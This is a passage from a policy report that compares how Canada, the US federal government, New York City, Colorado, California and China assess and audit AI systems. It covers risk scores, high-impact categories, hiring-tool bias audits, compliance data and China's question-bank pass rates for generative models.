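| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head (the department's top official) | Treasury Board |

The two mitigation points therefore change what the benefits department must do. At Level III, the system can only advise, and an officer must decide each case. At Level II, the system may refuse a disabled applicant by itself, a lower-ranking official can approve its use, and staff need less training. The department must still have an expert review the system, and it must give reasons to each refused applicant.

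The 2023 version was less strict at the lower levels, requiring no approval for Levels I and II and no training at Level I.

### Finding wrong refusals

The directive requires departments to test the data and the model for bias before launch and to monitor results on a schedule afterwards. The draft amendment added tests for accuracy and a duty to record and act on complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule they choose, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for Levels III and IV and for systems that handle many cases.

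Complaints reveal only some of the errors. Suppose the benefits system refuses 10,000 people a year and 4% of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of those 400 people appeals, the department learns of 40 errors. At Level III, officers would catch some of the others before the letters went out. At Level II, nobody has to look at each case, so there are few overrides to record.

A random sample would give a better figure. If experienced officers decided 500 of the refused applications from scratch, they would expect to find about 20 errors, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2.3% to 5.7%, or 230 to 570 wrong refusals a year. The officers would need a second sample to find wrong approvals, because people rarely complain about payments they should not have received.

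### Published Canadian assessments

One published assessment covers a system that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* puts it in Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, so it needed no peer review. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, and three more points would have put the system in Level II.

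On the current scale, 30 points would be only 18%, but the questions have also changed, so scores from different years are hard to compare. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that has studied the tool's revisions, reports that the secretariat's team calls the tool a work in progress.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI systems, compiled from the assessments and other sources, including answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. The assessments alone were not enough, because many government AI systems make no decisions about people and so do not need an assessment.

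The directive has limited legal force. Mabkhout notes in an article on such instruments that they lack a truly binding legal status. The directive's 2023 version let the Treasury Board choose the consequences of a breach, and the draft amendment dropped that section.

### High-impact AI in the United States

The American rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. The new memorandum merged the two categories but kept most of the safeguards, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains.

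AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists 15 groups of uses presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, traffic control, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who can receive federal benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

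The benefits system would almost certainly be high-impact if it learned from past cases. If it only applied rules people had written, it would fall outside the memorandum's definition of AI, but the Canadian directive would cover it. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems and exempts the intelligence agencies from the duties for high-impact uses.

An agency with a high-impact system has to follow seven minimum practices. It must first test the system under realistic conditions. If the vendor will not give access to the underlying model, the agency can send queries to the system and study the answers. The agency must then write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible harm to people's rights, with a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept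 the risk.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or its surroundings, and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should have access to a prompt human review and an appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public should be able to submit comments. The memorandum does not require a person to make the final decision, whereas Canada does from Level III up. It also sets no interval for reassessment, but the agency must have rules for reassessing a system that is significantly modified, which includes any change that makes the earlier evaluation misleading.

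### Stopping, piloting and waiving

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. This is a stronger remedy than most management-based rules offer, because it ends the use of the system rather than only imposing a financial penalty. But the agency judges its own compliance, and the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a refused applicant cannot rely on it to demand that the agency switch the system off.

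Pilot programmes are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt out where possible and must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. For example, an agency might argue that waiting for an independent review would leave it without a working fraud check during a disaster. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Some agencies set a stricter standard. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

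### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

U.S. federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, and classed 445 of them as high-impact (GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026)). That is 12%, close to the 13% that the CIO Council's *AI in Action* reported for uses affecting rights or safety under the old definition. Veterans Affairs alone had 215.

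Some agencies were far behind before the deadline. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. The news site FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and checked the inventories they had published. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found a mixture of compliance, reclassification and silence:

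| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 in operation; four others retired or moved back to development |
| State | One retired; no appeal process listed for the other two |
| NASA | One, with no independent review and monitoring still in development |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One reclassified as not high-impact; one in operation without all the practices |
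| Energy | Two in operation, both reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | No updated inventory |

In these inventories, agencies had stopped or pulled back five high-impact uses and reclassified three. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements, but did not say how many.

FedScoop found that very few agencies were using waivers. One of them, the Energy Department, waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. Other agencies may have had little need for waivers, or they may have kept systems running without complying or requesting one. According to its inventory, NASA did the latter with its one high-impact use, though a spokesperson said the system had proper guardrails.

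The most worrying gap is at Homeland Security, whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by photographing them and searching a database. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that a partial government shutdown, which had affected the department for more than 50 days, did not excuse the gap because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

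The agencies report these figures themselves, and their past reporting has been poor. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them.

### Should duties follow a score or a category?

A risk score lets the duties increase in steps. A Canadian department can use a program that sorts routine mail without a minister's approval, but a Level IV system needs approval from someone more senior than a middle manager. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and it usually wants the system to go ahead. It can see the cut-offs, and when it has to decide whether an effect is "moderate" or "high", it can sincerely convince itself that the right answer is the one that saves a year of work.

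Defenders of the score can point out that the department must publish its answers, so applicants' lawyers and journalists can challenge them. A senior official must also approve the assessment, and the deduction is limited to 15%, so good paperwork cannot make a very dangerous system score as harmless. The draft amendment would require expert reviewers to examine the assessment as well as the system. However, expert review starts at Level II, so a department that understates the risk enough to reach Level I avoids the reviewers who might have noticed.

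Duties set by a category are hard to apply to systems near its boundary. Suppose two American agencies use the same model to predict which benefit claims are fraudulent. One refuses claims mainly on the model's prediction and must follow all seven practices. The other treats the prediction as one of several factors an officer considers and decides that it is not a principal basis, so it has none of those duties. If its officers accept the prediction 99 times in 100, its applicants are no safer than the first agency's. The Canadian directive would cover both systems, because it includes those that only support a decision. The EU's list of high-risk uses and the computation thresholds in laws on frontier models also have this boundary problem.

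The main argument for the single category is its simplicity. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* argues that it makes internal assessment easier and concentrates effort on systems with significant consequences. An agency must also explain in writing why a system on the list of presumed uses is exempt, and the chief AI officer can overturn that decision at any time. Within the category, OMB expects effort to be proportionate to risk, so a chatbot need not get as much testing as a diagnostic tool. Safeguards do not move a system out of the category, so the American benefits agency would still have to follow all seven practices even if it earned every mitigation point in the Canadian questionnaire.

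The reclassifications of April 2026 show how much depends on the agency's own judgement, though they are not proof of abuse. The two systems the Energy Department reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and probably neither was a principal basis for anything important. Although the test is simple, FedScoop found in 2025 that the steps agencies took to decide what was high-impact varied in complexity.

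A category works better than a score when a system has one grave effect, because no other factor can offset that effect, but a score better distinguishes the many systems that fall between trivial and grave. A government could use both by adding a minimum level to the score, so that any system able to refuse someone an essential benefit would be rated at least Level III, however many mitigation points the department earned. The benefits department could still publish its bias tests and log its overrides, but an officer would have to decide each case.

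## Yearly audits of hiring software and impact assessments in Colorado and California

Canada's directive and the American memorandum bind only government bodies, but New York City, Colorado and California have written rules that cover private employers using software to sort job applicants. New York City requires an independent bias audit every year. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required yearly impact assessments, then replaced it before it took effect. California requires companies to assess risks to privacy. They must assess existing systems by the end of December 2027, the same month the EU's high-risk duties for hiring systems begin.

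### What New York City's law covers

New York City passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law and the city's detailed rule (City of New York, *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2021) cover software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give people a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion.

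The rule defines that phrase narrowly. It applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. For example, the law applies if a bank ranks applicants by giving a software score 40% of the weight, and work experience and a written test 30% each. If the bank changes the weights to one third each, the score no longer outweighs either of the other two, and the bank can use the same software on the same applicants without an audit.

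An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the audit date, the source of the data and the results for each group. Under the law, a software update does not by itself require a new audit.

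The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, though a general notice on its jobs page is enough. The notice must state which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and how to request a different selection process. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it to agree.

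A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is

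0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

For tools that only give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. They calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law does not require them to test for bias by age or disability.

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes the figure, although rejected applicants could sue the employer under discrimination law.

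The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in any large pool. An audit under this law can therefore reveal unequal treatment of groups, but it won't show whether the tool makes errors such as misreading two-column CVs.

An overall ratio can hide differences between types of job. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired, not a statistically significant difference. When the researchers looked at each stage separately, they found five disparities. The ratio between the sexes at shortlisting was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries. They concluded that an audit limited to overall selection rates, such as New York's, would have found nothing wrong.

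### A group of four

The City of New York's rule includes an invented example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Five of its 14 combined groups are:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 12 | 75% | 1.00 |
| White men | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 3 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 | 3 | 75% | 1.00 |
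| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.67 |

The last group's ratio of 0.67 is weak evidence of bias because the group has only four women. If one more of them had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00, and with one fewer it would have been 0.33. A single person can also change every other group's ratio. If all four Pacific Islander men had scored above the median, their rate of 100% would have become the new baseline, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

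Chance alone often produces low ratios in small groups. Suppose a fair tool gives each applicant a 50% chance of selection, and the most selected group is large enough to have a rate of almost exactly 50%. A group of four will show a ratio below 0.8 if the tool selects none or one of them, which happens 31% of the time. For a group of ten the figure is 17%, and for a group of 400 it is practically zero. Bias can also go undetected in small groups. If each member of a group of ten has only a 35% chance of selection, the group will still show a ratio of 0.8 or higher about half the time. JD Supra's *Summarizing the Updated Final Rules* advises caution with ratios from small samples.

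The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the group's size and rate. A group's share of the pool is a poor guide to whether its ratio is reliable. The four women are 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to calculate their ratio. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. The audits that Wright and colleagues collected omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. A confidence interval next to each ratio would have been better because it would show readers which ratios to ignore.

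### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker would. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list consisting mostly of companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites, but did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

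Researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so the 5% with a published audit is not a compliance rate. An employer with nothing on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may have emailed its notices or posted its audit on a page the students did not find. It may also have never heard of the law, be using the tool while it looks for an auditor, or have kept its audit private. Some of these would breach the law and others would not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

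Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The 23 may all have been right, because the law's definition is so narrow. American federal agencies can also judge for themselves whether a use is covered, but they must explain in writing why a listed use is exempt. New York could similarly require every large employer to state on its jobs page whether it uses hiring software and whether it considers the software covered. A missing audit would then be much easier to interpret, and a false statement would itself break the law.

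Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found more audits, collecting 116 in 44 reports by early November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so nobody could see whether a tool had improved.

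They also found that many audits lacked data on some applicants' sex or race, and these gaps can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. If another 40 women left the question about sex blank and 12 of them advanced, the true ratio is 0.77. The rule requires auditors to state how many applicants had missing data, but not to estimate how much those applicants could change the ratio.

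### Why the published results look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But people in the audit business, interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' companion study, *Auditing Work*, said that in their experience many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also reported that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The small number of low ratios therefore may not mean that hiring tools are mostly fair.

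The published record can be misleading even if only a few employers withhold their audits. Suppose ten employers commission audits and six of the audits show a ratio below 0.8. If five of those six employers withhold the results, the public sees five audits, four of them favourable, although most of the tools failed.

Employers have a strong reason to withhold bad audit results. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. They cannot prove that employers are hiding bad results, but the fines are low and unlikely enough that a company's lawyers could reasonably recommend doing so.

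Withholding also weakens the case for relying on independent auditors. The rule bars an auditor from owning shares in the vendor but lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues point to research on air pollution in which companies and their outside auditors supplied false data. In one such study, an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, paid the auditors from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the factories hired themselves, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

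The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the way the auditors were paid. A factory's emissions are also easier to measure again than a hiring tool's effects. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the method of appointing auditors matters, and New York could adopt most of its changes without altering what the auditors calculate. Lawmakers who want outside audits of frontier developers also have to decide how the auditors are appointed.

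### One problem or at least seventeen

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

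The 17 potential violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has proved them, and one company may account for several. Even so, the difference between one and 17 is too large to be explained by borderline cases. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it used neither when judging possible violations.

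The department knew about the 32 companies because all of them had published audits. Neither count therefore includes employers that use a covered tool but have published no audit, which is the more serious breach.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that skipped the audit, the summary or the notice. But an applicant who never got a notice has no particular reason to suspect that software was involved. And when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why.

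Wright and colleagues thought the law did not let the department investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had the resources only for a mainly complaint-driven approach. Its lack of evidence is a weak defense, because a department that waits for complaints, and loses most of them, would see little evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread.

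The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the department promised to record complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

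The department has since become more active in general. Sam Levine, who used to work at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the department now has more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement as a result. That forecast, from November, covers all of the department's work, and the new staff will have to divide their time between hiring software and many other consumer and labour laws.

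### Colorado's assessments that never came due

Colorado's AI Act (SB 24-205), passed in 2024, covered lending, housing, health care and other important decisions as well as hiring, and it placed duties on both developers and deployers. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment, which it could write itself, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The 90-day requirement would have closed the gap that New York's law left for updates.

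No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's original AI law. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued to challenge the law in April 2026, and that enforcement was then suspended. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) reports that on 14 May, before a court had decided the case, the state repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

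The main duties in Colorado's new AI law concern individual decisions. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026), a Chinese-language news report by 葉, describes these duties, which do not include a yearly assessment. Developers must tell deployers the system's purpose, its known limits and the kinds of data they trained it on. Deployers must keep records and notify people before using the system for an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the software's role in it, and to tell the person how to request a human review. People can also correct wrong data about themselves.

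PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results. The new law may work better than an assessment would have for some faulty outputs. For example, if the software misread an applicant's dates of employment, the applicant is most likely to notice, and a human reviewer can correct the error within days.

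It is much less useful against bias. Suppose a tool rejects 60% of women and 50% of men. Each rejected woman receives an explanation, perhaps that she has too little sales experience. The explanations may all be true, but none of them shows that the tool gives sales experience more weight than the job requires, or that it rejects women more often. Someone has to compare the groups to see that, and the new law's duties leave the comparison to a deployer that chooses to make it or an attorney general who asks for the deployer's records.

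The new law reaches further than New York's in one respect. It applies when the software "materially influences" a decision, which includes ranking, scoring or recommending people in a way that has more than a trivial effect. It would probably cover the bank that gave its software score a third of the weight. The threshold for a trivial effect is still undecided. The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026 with a low and a high threshold for comment, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October.

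Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. Mills reported in October that enforcement remained suspended because of the xAI suit, so the state may not be able to enforce the law when it takes effect in January.

### California's risk assessments

California's risk assessment duty is part of its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) adopted regulations in July 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The regulations apply to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act, which also protects job applicants.

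In California, a business must assess the risks if it handles personal information in any of six ways, according to Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026). JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations* explains that these include selling or sharing the information, processing sensitive information, and using automated technology for a "significant decision" or training it for that purpose. Significant decisions include those about hiring, housing, lending and health care.

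The regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making (Mondaq's *New CCPA Regulations Receive Final Approval*). A company whose recruiter actually reviews each application may therefore not need an assessment on this ground, though it could still need one because it processes sensitive information. This makes the duty harder to avoid than New York's, which depends on a single definition.

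The assessment must describe the purpose of the processing, the data, the benefits, the risks and the measures that reduce them. Employees who work with the data have to take part. The business can reuse an assessment it wrote for another law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, if it covers the same points.

Suppose a retailer has screened applicants with software since 2024 and plans to add a second tool that scores video interviews. Its deadlines are:

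| Event | What the retailer must do |
|---|---|
| The older tool stays in use | Complete the first assessment by 31 December 2027 |
| The retailer introduces the video tool | Complete an assessment before using it |
| Either tool changes materially | Update the assessment within 45 days |
| Nothing changes | Review the assessment at least every three years |
| It completed assessments in 2026 or 2027 | Send information about them to the agency by 1 April 2028 |
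| It completes assessments in later years | Send information every year |

Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI, Cyber Audits, and Risk Governance* gives the 45-day limit, and Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) describes the yearly filings. California uses the combination that Colorado abandoned, a fixed interval plus a trigger for changes, but its interval is three years instead of one. The long interval matters most for drift. If the retailer's applicants change gradually while the software stays the same, the retailer may not have to assess the risks again until 2030.

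The agency does not automatically receive the assessments. Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) explains that a business sends the agency information about them, such as a contact person and the period covered. The business must also attest that it completed the required assessments, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). It keeps the assessments for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing them, and the agency can demand to see them.

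This spares the agency from reading thousands of reports, and it solves part of New York's problem because the agency can check whether a company's signed attestation is true. But a company can meet every deadline with a poor assessment. The regulations do not require an outside auditor or a published impact ratio, so an applicant the retailer rejects in California will learn less about how its software treats different groups than an applicant rejected in New York by an employer that obeys the law. The agency will learn more only if it asks for the full assessments and has staff who can judge them.

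## China's security assessments: question banks and pass rates

The EU leaves providers to choose their own accuracy thresholds, and New York City sets no minimum impact ratio. China's national standard for generative AI does set a pass mark. At least 90% of a model's answers to test questions must be free of 31 listed risks. Companies run this test as part of a security assessment, which many of them must carry out to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", so translations differ.)

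### Which services need an assessment

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must assess a service's security and file its algorithms with the authorities if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define these phrases, but a chatbot that millions of people can ask about politics is an obvious candidate. A dosing tool that only a hospital's own pharmacists use would fall outside the Measures, although its errors could kill patients. The duty to assess therefore depends more on a service's public influence than on the physical harm it could do.

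By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). An app that only calls a filed model registers with the local internet regulator instead, and 955 apps and functions had done so. Such an app must tell users which filed or registered service it uses. The app also depends heavily on that model's safety, even if it uses the model for something the model's test barely covered, such as advising people in debt.

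If a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn it or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

### Companion services and the user thresholds

In 2026 China added rules for AI companions (Cyberspace Administration of China, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, full Japanese translation). The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, study aids and work assistants are exempt unless they do the same.

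The provider of a companion service must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial internet regulator when:

- it launches the service or adds companion features to an existing one
- new technology changes the service significantly
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- the service may endanger national security or the public interest.

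Regulators can also order an assessment at any time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the rule that a launch triggers an assessment as requiring the assessment before launch. Companies probably do have to complete it by then in practice, because app stores must check a companion app's assessment and can refuse to list the app.

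A service that started small must assess itself again when it reaches a user threshold. This is sensible because a fault could then affect more people, but the rules do not specify whether a service that grows from 100,000 users to 10 million must repeat the assessment. The provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper every year and can inspect a provider on site.

The assessment must cover the service's training data, how old its users are and how long they spend on it, how it handles complaints, and how it responds to people in crisis. If a user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the provider must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The provider must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and it may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*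 (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they "only wanted to chat with AI".

The rules require a provider to evaluate its crisis detection system but set no pass mark. If 200 of a service's 100,000 monthly users express suicidal intent and the software recognises 90% of them, it misses 20 people a month. The provider could therefore describe the system accurately in the report without measuring how many people it misses.

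Fines are at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. In serious cases regulators can also order the provider to stop the service. Before the rules took effect, they led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw user-created agents from Doubao and Qwen, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

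A separate set of measures, issued in March 2026, requires ethics reviews of AI research and development. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that after an institution's own committee has done its review, experts must re-examine three kinds of work: human-machine systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health, algorithms that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. A company can skip the expert stage if it has already completed a generative AI filing that included an ethics review.

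### The 31 risks

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025, contains the test for generative AI and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its predecessor, TC260-003, has almost the same numbers and was published as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

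A provider must first build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk on the list:

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 | 450 |
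| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in high-risk services | 2 | Gross errors or useless answers in medicine, counselling, finance or automatic control | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. The bank must cover every language and every kind of output the service offers, and the provider should update it at least once a month. The provider should also keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week.

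The last group contains faulty outputs, and the others consist mostly of outputs that the authorities consider harmful.

### Sampling and refusals

The provider draws random samples from its question banks and its training data:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, marked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers, marked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
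| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each kind | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% minimum for answers is in the main text of the standard. The other figures in this table, and the sizes of the question banks, are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

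A model that refused everything would produce no forbidden content and pass the first refusal test, but it would fail the second. The questions it must not refuse cover China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every question about politics. For example, a model would probably have to explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a leaflet calling for its overthrow.

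The 2024 document let the provider assess itself or hire an outside firm. A self-assessment required the signatures of the company's legal representative and of the people responsible for the safety and legal parts, though one person could sign in two roles. A report could conclude that the company met the requirements only "partially", as long as it gave reasons.

Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard. They know which tests a developer can run, but they have a reason to prefer tests their own models can pass.

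### What 900 passes out of 1,000 show

Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers pass. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is

90% ± 1.96 × 0.95 ≈ 88% to 92%

A model that meets the requirement may still fail one in ten questions like these. If users asked it a million such questions a month, it would give about 100,000 unacceptable answers. Users might see fewer, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's raw output, before any filter removes or changes it. Most users also ask about recipes and homework far more often than about subversion, so a 10% failure rate on the test does not mean 10% of all answers are unsafe.

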